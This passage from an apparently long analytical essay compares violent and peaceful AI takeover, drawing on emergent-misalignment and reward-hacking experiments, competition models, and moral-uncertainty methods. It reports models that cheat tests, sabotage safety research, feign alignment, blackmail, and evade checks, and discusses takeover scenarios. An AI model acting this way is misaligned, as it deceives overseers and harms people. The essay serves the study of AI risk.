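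A more pessimistic commenter expected any AI capable of taking over to have nearly random goals. The commenter argued that such an AI would behave well in training whatever it wanted, so training would reinforce the behaviour without favouring any particular goal. On this view, a takeover would barely change the estimate of whether the AI's aims were good, because they were almost certainly bad already. If only 1% of AIs in the worked example had good aims, the chance that an AI which seized power had good aims would be about 0.3%.

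If nearly all AIs have worthless aims, as this view holds, the galaxies will be used about equally badly whether or not the AIs that get them are willing to use force. This supports Greenblatt's claim that the two outcomes are about equally bad. Willingness to use force matters most to the long-run comparison when AIs vary a lot and some of them would be good successors.

Commenters also disputed Davidson's expectation that AIs would have aims people could recognise. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AIs both learn. One critic pointed out that AIs trained by reward often learn goals their trainers never intended, such as a system meant to identify tumours that learned to identify rulers instead. Another participant replied that this shows only that an AI may not care about what we asked it to, since a ruler is still a familiar human concept. The critic accepted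 this but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise, though he admitted he had no strong evidence.

The friendliness of present AIs doesn't settle the matter either. One commenter regarded Claude as a character that an AI plays because of its training and instructions. Someone else asked how a role would differ from a real character if the AI plays it in every relevant situation. That is a good reply for ordinary use, but nobody has observed an AI in a situation anything like having just taken over the world.

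### Experiments on whether bad traits go together

Researchers can teach a model to misbehave in one narrow way and check whether it then misbehaves in others, though they can't observe an AI that has taken over the world. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for and didn't warn them about the flaws. The trained model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

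Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of model for comparison. One learned to write secure code in response to the same requests. The other learned to write the same insecure code, but for users who had explicitly requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned in the tests. The researchers suggested that the purpose matters because helping a teacher doesn't require bad intentions. If so, a model trained on misbehaviour learns how to misbehave and also learns to act like the sort of assistant that would do so.

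The harm can be hard to detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was told to answer the same questions in a format used for code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

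Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues also found that the legitimate purpose protected models less than it first seemed to. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions resembled the requests for teaching material, but almost never on the standard questions.

These results complicate the two-trait example, which assumes that each AI has one fixed set of aims. The same model could seem decent in most conversations and malicious in a few. An AI in a position to take over would probably face circumstances it had never encountered in training, and we might not know how it would behave in them.

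Anthropic studied reward hacking, a form of misbehaviour that arises more naturally. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program stop before the tests that would expose its errors. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat in this way. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged research on AI safety, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. But when the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider problems.

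Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. They then checked, among other things, whether it would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that could detect misaligned AIs. In another test, the model was an assistant at a trading firm and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.

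Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned across these tests, unless they had been told that cheating was acceptable. Models that had been told this scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Since the models with and without this instruction both cheated in training, the difference between them must come from how the instructions presented the cheating.

To change the model's beliefs before it learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny then trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when someone argued against it. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On the researchers' combined measure, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five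 runs without the documents. We therefore can't tell how cheating will affect a model from what it says about cheating.

A further experiment trained a model on about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialist answers to ethical questions. After learning to cheat, this model gave many more consequentialist answers, while a model that had learned to cheat without training on the documents did not. Developers might create or strengthen links between traits through their training text, perhaps without meaning to. A link with consequentialism would be especially relevant to takeover if Davidson is right that consequentialist agents generally want power.

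Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. When GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, two other freely available models, learned to cheat on a varied set of coding tasks, they often tried to cheat on new tasks but showed almost no broader misalignment, though both could become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The result may depend on the training method, the variety of the tasks or what a model has already learned to associate with cheating.

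The experiments support the view that different kinds of misconduct can occur together in the same model. They provide weaker evidence about restraint and ultimate aims, because most of the tests measure conduct. An AI that cheats on a programming test and then blackmails someone has shown a lack of restraint twice, but we still don't know what it would do if it controlled a galaxy. The praise for Nazis and the reasoning about harmful goals are closer to evidence of bad aims, though a model may produce such answers without having any stable aim. So it is reasonable to expect AIs that seize power to have somewhat worse aims than average, but no experiment supports a particular ratio, such as the three to one in the worked example.

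Some serious rule-breaking by AI agents in 2026 appears to have been motivated by the assigned task rather than by hostility. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) summarises an August investigation with the evaluation organisation METR, which found that agents worked for days to trick a scoring program. This limits what we can infer about an AI's attitude to people from its use of force, since it might attack them only because they stood between it and a high score. But even if it had no ill will towards anyone, an AI that took over the world to protect its score might have no worthwhile use for the galaxies.

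## Which AIs would win control through competition

AIs that gained the cosmos lawfully would also be a selected group. They would have gained it without force, which is some evidence of restraint. But they would have outcompeted other AIs, first for customers, then for money and eventually for stars. An AI could do well in one of these contests and badly in the next, and none of them directly rewards making good use of a galaxy.

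### Competing for customers

As long as AIs depend on people, they spread only if developers keep building them and customers keep paying for them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this makes AIs less likely to develop the drive to grab resources and keep rivals away, which animals evolved because they had to compete for food and territory. People select AIs that satisfy their users, so the paper predicts that AIs will become submissive or sycophantic. Its greater concern is that such AIs will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make those beliefs more extreme.

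But customers can judge an AI only by the behavior they see. Someone who asks an AI for help with her taxes finds out whether it is accurate and polite, but learns almost nothing about what it would do if it controlled a galaxy. Developers test AIs more thoroughly, but AIs can also adapt to tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models populations of AIs in which high scores lead to deployment and funding. At one extreme of the model, AIs get better at passing alignment tests while their values don't improve.

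Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AIs that really help people. In their mathematical model, an AI can use its resources to help people or to copy itself. A lineage of AIs (those descended from the same system) gains no advantage over its rivals by making humanity richer unless people reward that lineage in particular, because the rivals benefit from the added wealth too.

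Their main example of such a reward is repair. AIs that share software and data centres can all fail at once, and people may restore the helpful ones first. Helping people then works like insurance, because a lineage of helpful AIs grows more slowly in good years but recovers from bad ones. This advantage disappears if people can't tell reliably enough which AIs have helped them, if AIs become good enough at repairing themselves, or if AIs multiply until human help is spread too thinly to matter. People may also stop checking on AIs, since everyone benefits when somebody else does the work.

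Lo and Zhao find that weak penalties don't deter AIs from being unhelpful, while very strong ones can give them more reason to fake good behaviour or evade checks. If people enforce good behaviour by limiting deployment and later lift the limits, the behaviour gradually erodes unless people reward it in some other way.

The model describes how AIs treat people, so we can't use it to infer what AIs ultimately want. It suggests that people's choices shape AIs most while AIs still need people. That influence could be almost gone by the time AIs are about to take most of the cosmos.

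### Competing for money

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition among companies and armed forces to produce AIs that replace human workers, deceive others and gain power. This could happen even if nobody wanted it, because companies that refused to use such AIs would lose business to those that did. He argues more generally that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others.

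"Selfish" has an unusually broad meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks, applies it to traits that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. Its examples include an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers and an AI that helps develop more intelligent AIs whose workings are harder to understand. An AI could do either without caring about itself. Even if competition favours AIs that are selfish in this sense, their ultimate aims might be good.

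Bostrom described a deeper loss in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a world of digital minds in which those that spend time on play, art or friendship lose out to those that only work. Minds might also gradually hand over their thinking to specialised programs, until nothing conscious remained. Such a civilisation could be technologically advanced and still contain nobody whose life was going well. Bostrom thought that, under some conditions, the world could avoid this only by coordinating to control its own evolution.

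A small experiment shows how a market can remove a valuable trait without anyone intending it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up groups of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers copied the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, altered them, and gave them to a replacement.

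In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, and their average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Agents in the other market lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. They began by writing about 309 tokens per answer, enough to bankrupt a typical agent in five rounds. By the end they wrote about 160, and their accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. Random rewriting can't explain the fall, because accuracy finished at 67% when the researchers removed agents at random instead.

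Accuracy fell because this model calculates better when it writes out its working. An AI's kindness could disappear in the same way if it happened to be linked to a habit that a market penalised. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen, because it tested arithmetic rather than kindness and the researchers chose a link they already knew about. The agents also had no memory and never learned how they earned money, so they couldn't plan around the charge, whereas AIs that could compete for galaxies would presumably understand the competition they were in.

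Small differences in growth can matter a great deal if competition lasts. Suppose one lineage of AIs grows at 10% a year and another at 11%, and the faster one starts with 1% of all resources. After t years, the ratio of the faster lineage's resources to the slower one's is

(1/99) × (1.11/1.10)ᵗ.

After 500 years the ratio is about 0.93, so the faster lineage holds 48% of everything. After 1,000 years it holds about 99%. If it grew at 12%, it would hold half after about 255 years.

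Neither lineage could keep growing this fast for that long, however. If power use grew 10% a year from humanity's present level, it would reach the Sun's whole output in about 320 years, and the faster lineage would still hold only about 15% of that power. To keep growing, they would then need other stars, and no ship can travel faster than light. A trait that gives a slight advantage in growth might therefore decide little on Earth but could decide much more in space.

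### Competing for stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out which settlers would end up at the frontier of an expanding civilization. In his model, a ship (a "seed") lands at a star or other source of materials, grows a colony there and sends out more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an unoccupied star, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonies have varied values and act independently. He assumed the process goes on long enough for selection to determine how settlers at the frontier behave.

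Let x be the distance between one colony and the next, T the time from one landing to the next, and G the average number of seeds from each colony that reach new stars. The settlers at the very front are those whose choices

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

If colonies at the front could produce more than one surviving successor on average, some of their descendants could pull ahead by leaving a little earlier and producing fewer successors. This continues until G, the average number of surviving successors per colony, falls to 1 and no more speed can be gained. A colony that stayed longer to build something lasting would fall behind.

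Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Settlers who fell behind would still have their ancestors' preferences, so they would hurry after the frontier instead of building stable civilizations. If AIs spread this way, most of the cosmos could contain little of value even with some of its resources unused.

Slower settlers with other values might use what the first wave left behind. Hanson notes that a second wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half as much space, since volume grows with the cube of distance. He mostly doesn't explore these slower waves, and calls this perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

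The result also depends on how many times settlers stop. *Space races* points out that the distances between settlements are small in Hanson's model, which allows many generations and therefore a lot of selection. If ships instead flew straight to distant galaxies, few generations would separate Earth from the edge of the reachable universe, and the settlers' values might be much the same on arrival as at launch.

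### How patient AIs could keep up

Competition may not favour bad values if AIs can plan far enough ahead. Suppose both lineages in the growth example earn 11% a year, but the slower one spends one percentage point of that on creating happy beings. It could instead grow at 11% like its rival and create the happy beings once the competition is over. After 500 years it would still have 99% of the resources, instead of 52%. An AI that cares equally about all times would postpone five centuries of happiness to have almost twice as much for billions of years.

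AIs that wanted to fill the galaxies with paperclips would have the same reason to wait. If all patient AIs saved as much as they could, their rates of saving would not depend on their ultimate aims. Selection would then remove impatient AIs without changing the balance between good and bad aims.

Evolution didn't work like this on Earth because animals don't plan for the distant future. An animal leaves more offspring if it wants food, safety and sex for their own sake, so selection favoured those desires. People can plan, but they can't pass their values on to their children exactly, and a charity that lasts for centuries gradually takes on the values of the staff it hires. An AI might be able to copy its aims almost perfectly by comparing many copies and correcting errors.

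In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses a general form of this reply, the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from Christiano. It holds that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can adopt their rivals' strategies. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser could gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally built.

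In a race to settle space, the difference could be tiny. A ship that settles stars has to carry a vast amount of technical information anyway, and an instruction to create good lives after the race would add very little. If the instruction slowed the ship by one part in a trillion, the ship would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. A rival that left a year later would need about a trillion light years to catch up, but the expansion of the universe makes all but a small fraction of that distance unreachable.

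Being patient helps an AI preserve only the goals it can postpone, though. An AI that wants people alive now to have good lives has to spend resources on them now. If competition is intense before the race into space begins, it could eliminate concern for living people while leaving plans for the distant future intact. The cosmos might then keep its long-run value even though the competition was very bad for people on Earth.

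### When good values would still lose

The reply fails if an AI's good values put it at a competitive disadvantage at every step. Carlsmith's most extreme example is an AI with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted to use galaxies for anything else, even paperclips, would have little left if it did the same. But if it refused and travelled 1% more slowly, it would lose a one-year lead after only about a hundred light years.

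Less exotic values could also slow an AI down. It might refuse to lie or steal, protect fragile human bodies, or take time to think about whether its plans were right. It might also use resources to make sure its successors kept its values, which a rival that didn't care what its successors wanted wouldn't need to do. The best way to win might involve making workers suffer, and an AI with good values would want to avoid that suffering because it is bad in itself.

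Carlsmith admits he is being slightly unfair when he picks the most competitive rival he can imagine. Many bad AIs would have fragile interests or scruples that put them at a disadvantage, and perhaps nobody would create an AI with locust-like values. But he thinks there is steady pressure toward such values, because an AI that comes to value growth for its own sake may grow a little faster than one that values growth only as a means to something else.

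How much locusts could take depends partly on whether settlers can defend what they have. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space. In that case, anyone who reached a star first could protect it with a small fraction of its resources, because attackers would have to send so much over such long distances. The commenter guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the value of the future.

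That estimate concerns fights over stars that somebody already holds, and a faster rival could still win the race to the unclaimed ones. The commenter also raised problems with the estimate. The most efficient structures for using a star's energy might be too large and slow to dodge an attack. Someone with few resources might also be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything in its path. The commenter gave about a 40% chance that a civilization could cause this.

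Agreements could stop some of the waste. Two AIs that want to use galaxies for different things both lose if they burn those galaxies in a race, so they have a reason to divide the galaxies beforehand. Locusts want the race itself, so they have no reason to agree. Other AIs would have to prevent anyone from creating locusts or stop locusts while they were still weak.

That would require somebody to monitor a whole civilization. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, also thinks the mix of strategies among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. *On Evolved Values* predicts that our descendants will mainly value reproduction unless a strong civilization-wide government halts evolution, and it warns that a civilization governed this way could slowly rot. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require restricting this kind of competition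 a good deal, but the power needed to do so frightens him because it could lead to tyranny or permanent stagnation.

Carlsmith also doubts that a world of locusts would be entirely worthless. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so many of them would be highly intelligent. If any mind that understands itself and the world well enough is conscious, such a world would contain a lot of consciousness, though not necessarily much happiness. It might also be more varied than a universe of identical paperclips, because competitors would keep changing their strategies. He still thinks a world of locusts is likely enough to be very bad that we shouldn't simply allow unlimited competition.

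### One victor or many competitors

In the invented example of violent seizure, 66% of the AIs with restraint had good aims (v = 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the rest). If all the AIs with restraint divide the cosmos equally and never fight, v is about 0.63 for someone with linear values. After a seizure, v was about 0.37 because the chance of good aims was a third.

Suppose that competition lasts for some time before the division, and that good aims reduce an AI's growth from 11% to 10% a year. After about 150 years, AIs with good aims hold a third of the resources, and the peaceful route is no better than a seizure. After 320 years they hold about a tenth, and v is about 0.18, half the figure for a seizure. If good aims reduced growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, the peaceful route's advantage would last almost 1,500 years.

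This comparison assumes that an AI that takes over violently faces no rivals afterwards. It could then use the galaxies as slowly and carefully as it liked, without wasting resources in a race or building weapons. But if its aims were bad, no other AI would be left to do something better.

Having many AIs makes it more likely that at least one uses part of the cosmos well. Suppose that one AI in ten would use its galaxies perfectly and the rest would waste theirs. A single victor chosen at random gives a 10% chance of a perfect future, while with an equal division among many AIs, a tenth of the resources are used well. For someone with linear values, the two are equally good on average. Someone whose values follow the logarithmic function, with returns diminishing from humanity's present power use, would strongly prefer the division, because a tenth of the stars provides about 97% of the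 possible value.

Trade could make the division even better. But a race that used up half of all resources would leave people with linear values only 5% on average, half of what a single victor would leave them on average. And someone who thinks a little suffering can cancel a lot of happiness may fear the division more than a single victor, because with so many AIs in control, at least one is likely to create suffering.

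Having many AIs doesn't guarantee variety in their aims, either. If a few companies trained nearly all of them by similar methods, their aims might all be good or all be bad. Competition can also reduce variety. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market that charged for tokens, all the agents left at the end descended from just one of the twenty founders in eight of the ten runs. In the market that fined mistakes, an average of about five founders still had descendants at the end.

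Lawful competition is therefore a reason to expect better use of the galaxies only if restrained AIs also have better aims and those aims hardly slow them down. Researchers could test part of this now by repeating the market experiment with agents that can profit from cheating. If honest agents survived only when customers could catch the cheats, that would support Lo and Zhao's concern about what happens as human checks weaken. Researchers could also tell some agents how the market works and see whether they manage to preserve a costly trait by saving first and spending later. For the race into space, we would need to know how much faster a ship travels if it burns ten times as much fuel. Engineers could estimate that long before any launch.

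## Calculating the comparison under different values

Someone who has chosen a long-run weight, decided how value grows with resources and estimated what AIs would do with the cosmos can put these judgements into one formula:

L = n × D + f × (1 − v).

This is a simple illustration, not a published model. L is the loss as a share of everything the person cares about, so 0.76 means a loss of 76%. D is the share of near-term value that the outcome destroys, and n is the weight the person gives to the near term. The second part multiplies the share of long-run value that the outcome destroys, 1 − v, by the long-run weight, f. Both parts measure losses against a future under human control.

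We can set D at 0.5 for a violent takeover, because Greenblatt guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that about half of the people alive would die. We can set D at 0 for a non-violent loss, because nobody dies.

The zero makes the peaceful outcome look slightly too good because it leaves out people's loss of independence, standing and secure property, as well as the chance that AIs attack them later. A 10% chance of a later attack that killed half of humanity would make D 0.05. The 0.5 also leaves out what the survivors lose, and Greenblatt notes that some people might meet fates as bad as death or worse. Most of these losses occur on both routes, so leaving them out affects the two totals more than the gap between them.

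### Six combinations of values and expectations

In the table, a dagger (†) marks an illustrative figure. The other inputs are Greenblatt's long-run weight of about 0.95 and a v of 0.2, the middle of his range for AIs that take over. D is 0.5 for every violent takeover and 0 for every non-violent loss.

| Values and expectations | f | v if violent | v if non-violent | Loss if violent | Loss if non-violent |
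|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long run matters most, and both routes lead to equally good AIs | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2† | 0.785 | 0.76 |
| The same weight, but the peaceful route leads to better AIs | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.3† | 0.785 | 0.665 |
| The same weight, but the peaceful route leads to worse AIs | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.1† | 0.785 | 0.855 |
| The same weight, but the peaceful route risks vast suffering | 0.95 | 0.2 | −0.06† | 0.785 | 1.007 |
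| People alive now matter most | 0.05† | 0.2 | 0.2† | 0.515 | 0.04 |
| Satiable values, with equal weight on the near term and the long run | 0.5† | 0.75† | 0.99† | 0.375 | 0.005 |

The first row supports Greenblatt's remark that the two outcomes are about equally bad, since the violent one is only about 3% worse. For someone who cares mostly about people alive now, the violent outcome is about thirteen times as bad as the nonviolent one, and for the person with satiable values it is 75 times as bad. All three could agree on how many people would die.

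The satiable row is reassuring only if AIs leave people much more than they need to survive. Its v of 0.75 for the violent route uses Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction and assumes that any survivors would have nearly all the resources they wanted. Suppose value follows the bounded function, and that reaching half the maximum takes a hundred times the power humanity uses now. Reaching 99% would then take about 10,000 times present power, which is roughly all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. If the survivors of a violent takeover lived in shelters on as much power as people use today, v would be below 0.01 and the loss would be about 0.75 instead of 0.375.

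The negative v in the fourth row averages a 95% chance that AIs preserve a fifth of the long-run value and a 5% chance that they create a future five times as bad as the human one would have been good. The loss is slightly more than 1, so this outcome is worse than one in which everybody dies and the galaxies stay empty forever. Greenblatt mentions that a takeover could also have negative value if AIs pick up strange preferences about humans in training and produce "somewhat net negative universes", though he thinks these would probably be much less bad than deliberately maximised suffering. If the violent route carried the same 5% risk as the peaceful one, its loss would be 1.032.

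### How much worse the peaceful AIs would have to be

The two outcomes are equally bad when v is lower on the peaceful route by

n × D / f.

If the gap is larger than this, the non-violent loss is worse, even though nobody dies. The table gives the break-even gap for several weights, using Greenblatt's estimate of deaths and Levin's higher one.

| Long-run weight (f) | Break-even gap if 50% die | Break-even gap if 89% die |
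|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 16.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.047 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

If AIs can do no better than people and no worse than leaving the cosmos empty, v lies between 0 and 1, and no gap can be larger than 1. On Greenblatt's estimate of deaths, the break-even gap reaches 1 when f is a third, so anyone who gives the long run less than a third of her points will consider the violent takeover worse, whatever she believes about selection effects. On Levin's estimate, the threshold is about 47%.

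Someone with Greenblatt's weights is in the opposite position. A gap of 0.026 outweighs all the near-term effects in the formula, and his range for v, from 0.1 to 0.3, is almost eight times as wide. Raising the death toll from 50% to 89% moves his break-even gap by only about 0.02. He would therefore learn more about which outcome is worse from a slightly better estimate of v than from settling how many people a takeover would kill.

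Selection effects can easily reverse the ranking, as they do in the invented population of 1,000 AIs. There, v was about 0.37 after a violent seizure and about 0.63 if all the AIs with restraint shared the cosmos. With f at 0.95, the loss is 0.62 for the violent route, of which the deaths account for only 0.025, and 0.35 for the peaceful one. But v on the peaceful route fell to about 0.18 after 320 years of competition that penalised good aims. The peaceful loss is then 0.78, and the violent takeover is clearly less bad.

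Small risks of a terrible future have a similar effect. If AIs would otherwise preserve a fifth of the value, each percentage point of risk that they create a future worth −5 lowers v by 0.052. For someone with an f of 0.95, an extra half percentage point of that risk on the peaceful route would matter about as much as four billion deaths. Nobody can estimate such risks that precisely. People with a very high f should therefore be unsure which outcome is worse, and "about as bad" describes their position well only if they expect the selection effects to roughly cancel.

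### Choosing when unsure which values are right

Many people don't know what their f should be. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) compare this kind of doubt to that of a government that knows every effect of a carbon tax but doesn't know how to weigh people alive now against people who will live later. The government couldn't resolve its doubt by learning more facts.

Someone in this position can still rank the two outcomes if she thinks v is the same for both, because the violent takeover is then worse at every f below 1. It is harder for her to decide which outcome to work on preventing. Suppose project A would reduce the chance of a violent takeover by one percentage point, and project B would reduce the chance of a non-violent loss by two. She is 90% confident in a view that counts only people alive now and 10% confident in a view that adds up all lives, including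 10²³ future ones. If v is 0.2 for both outcomes, the projects save these numbers of lives in expectation.

| | Counting only people alive now | Counting all lives |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 40 million | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Project B | 0 | 1.6 × 10²¹ |

She could simply choose A, following the view she finds most likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate a problem with this rule. Their example is someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is right, but divides that confidence equally among ten versions of it, and gives the other 10% to egoism. Egoism is then the most likely single theory, since each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so the rule could require an act that this person is 90% sure is wrong. The rule also ignores how much is at stake on each view.

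**Expected choiceworthiness** takes the stakes into account. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a moral theory. For each option, she multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her confidence in that theory and adds the results, as she would average over uncertain facts. MacAskill and his co-authors defend this as the default method.

In the example, B wins overwhelmingly, and it would still win if her confidence in the view that counts all lives were only one in ten trillion. She is nearly certain of the other view, but it has almost no influence because only 40 million lives are at stake under it. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord prove a more general result for a wide range of theories about the value of populations. As the number of possible lives grows, the view that adds up all wellbeing (or a close relative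 of it) "overpowers" the rest, however little confidence someone has in it. In one of their cases, people on Earth make a sacrifice to pay for missions that would start new civilisations on other planets. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take this result as a reason to reject the method.

The result also depends on the choice of units. Counting lives is natural here because the two views agree about what a good life is worth to someone alive now and disagree only about whether future people count. But she could instead give each view a total of 100 points for everything it values. Project A would then save 0.5 points on the first view and 0.8 on the second, while B would save 0 and 1.6. Weighted by her confidence in each view, A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.16. B scores higher only if her confidence in the second view is above about 38%.

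Greaves and Ord explain why such choices are hard to avoid. A theory may imply that one improvement is twice as good as another, but not how either compares with an improvement on a different theory's scale. In their example, one population has four people with an average wellbeing of 50, and another has sixteen people with an average of 25. Someone torn equally between valuing average and total wellbeing would prefer the larger population if she used these numbers as they stand. If she multiplied the averages by a million, she would prefer the smaller one, although this wouldn't change how the populations rank by average wellbeing.

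Theories with infinite stakes cause even more trouble. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, which strongly favours lying here, but gives 1% to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. By a simple calculation, he should not lie, even if he gives that theory only one chance in a billion. The same problem arises for anyone who gives slight credence to the view that no benefit can justify a violent seizure of power.

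MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts raises this problem too, since a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven would dominate ordinary decisions. They admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. They add that Doug could treat the absolute theory as only ranking options, not measuring how much better one is than another, so that it can't outweigh all the other theories. Their main reply shows that the problem isn't unique to expected choiceworthiness, but it doesn't help someone choose between A and B. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) instead treats theories like members of a society whose welfare has to be combined, and proposes methods intended to avoid fanatical results.

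**A moral parliament** limits the influence of high stakes on a decision. Bostrom described the idea in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009). Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to a person's confidence in it, regardless of how much is at stake according to the theory. The delegates bargain and vote on what she should do, and they can give up votes on issues that matter little to their theory in return for support on those that matter most. In Bostrom's example, someone with 10% confidence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism might live mostly selfishly but donate part of her income to research on existential risks.

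In the choice between A and B, the 90 delegates who count only people alive now would vote for A. The other ten might offer to support them on other questions if they agreed to spend a little on B. To stop a bare majority from ignoring everyone else, Bostrom has the delegates act as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates don't know this.

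Newberry and Ord support this approach but recognise that it can lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose a person is equally confident in three theories. The first ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the parliament's choice depends on which two options it votes on. A parliament that takes decisions one at a time can also make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Considering all of a person's decisions together would solve this, but nobody could do it in practice. It is also unclear which voting rules the parliament should use, and Newberry and Ord suggest that answering this fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal system of government.

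**Bargaining** makes the idea more precise by leaving out the voting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a standard solution from the economist and mathematician John Nash. With two theories, a person chooses the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂.

Here u is an option's value according to a theory, p is her confidence in that theory, and d is the value the theory assigns to the outcome if bargaining fails. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a trillion doesn't change which option wins, so she doesn't need to compare the theories' units.

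Suppose the person in the example can divide a budget between A and B, and each project's results are proportional to the money it gets. If bargaining fails, suppose each view gets what it would get if the other controlled the whole budget. If s is the share that goes to A, she maximises s^0.9 × (1 − s)^0.1, which is highest when s is 0.9. She therefore gives 90% to A and 10% to B, whether the future could contain 10²³ people or 10⁵⁸. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version that starts from a similar division, in which each theory receives resources in proportion to the person's confidence in it and the theories then bargain.

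Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find problems with the method that produces this appealingly even-handed division. Under the method, it is equally good for her to put the whole budget into A with a probability of 90% and into B with a probability of 10%, but few people who want to divide their money between causes would accept that gamble. Someone also has to choose d, because there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. With some choices of d, even a theory to which she gives only 1% credence can determine what she does.

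The method's answer can also depend on how a person groups her decisions. In one of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. She is equally confident in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense morality on which the killing matters far more. Under the method, if she considers both decisions together, she should let the two die and fund the work on extinction, which is nearly the best result on both theories. If she considers them separately, she should flip a coin for each.

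In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they instead call it an open question which of the two is better. Someone choosing between A and B can meanwhile try several methods and see whether they agree. If B wins only when she counts in lives, her decision depends on that choice of units, and she should be much less confident in it than she would be judging by the huge numbers alone.

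### Errors that spoil the comparison

People who agree on the formula can still get misleading results if they change the baseline partway through. Judging the peaceful outcome against the present and the violent one against a human-run cosmos greatly exaggerates the difference, although either baseline would be reasonable if used for both outcomes.

Smaller changes in the baseline also affect the result. Greenblatt's estimate of a ninth is relative to a future under his own control, and it implies a value of 0.17 relative to human control. Using a ninth in the formula instead of 0.17 would make v too low by 0.056, more than twice the break-even gap for a person with his weights.

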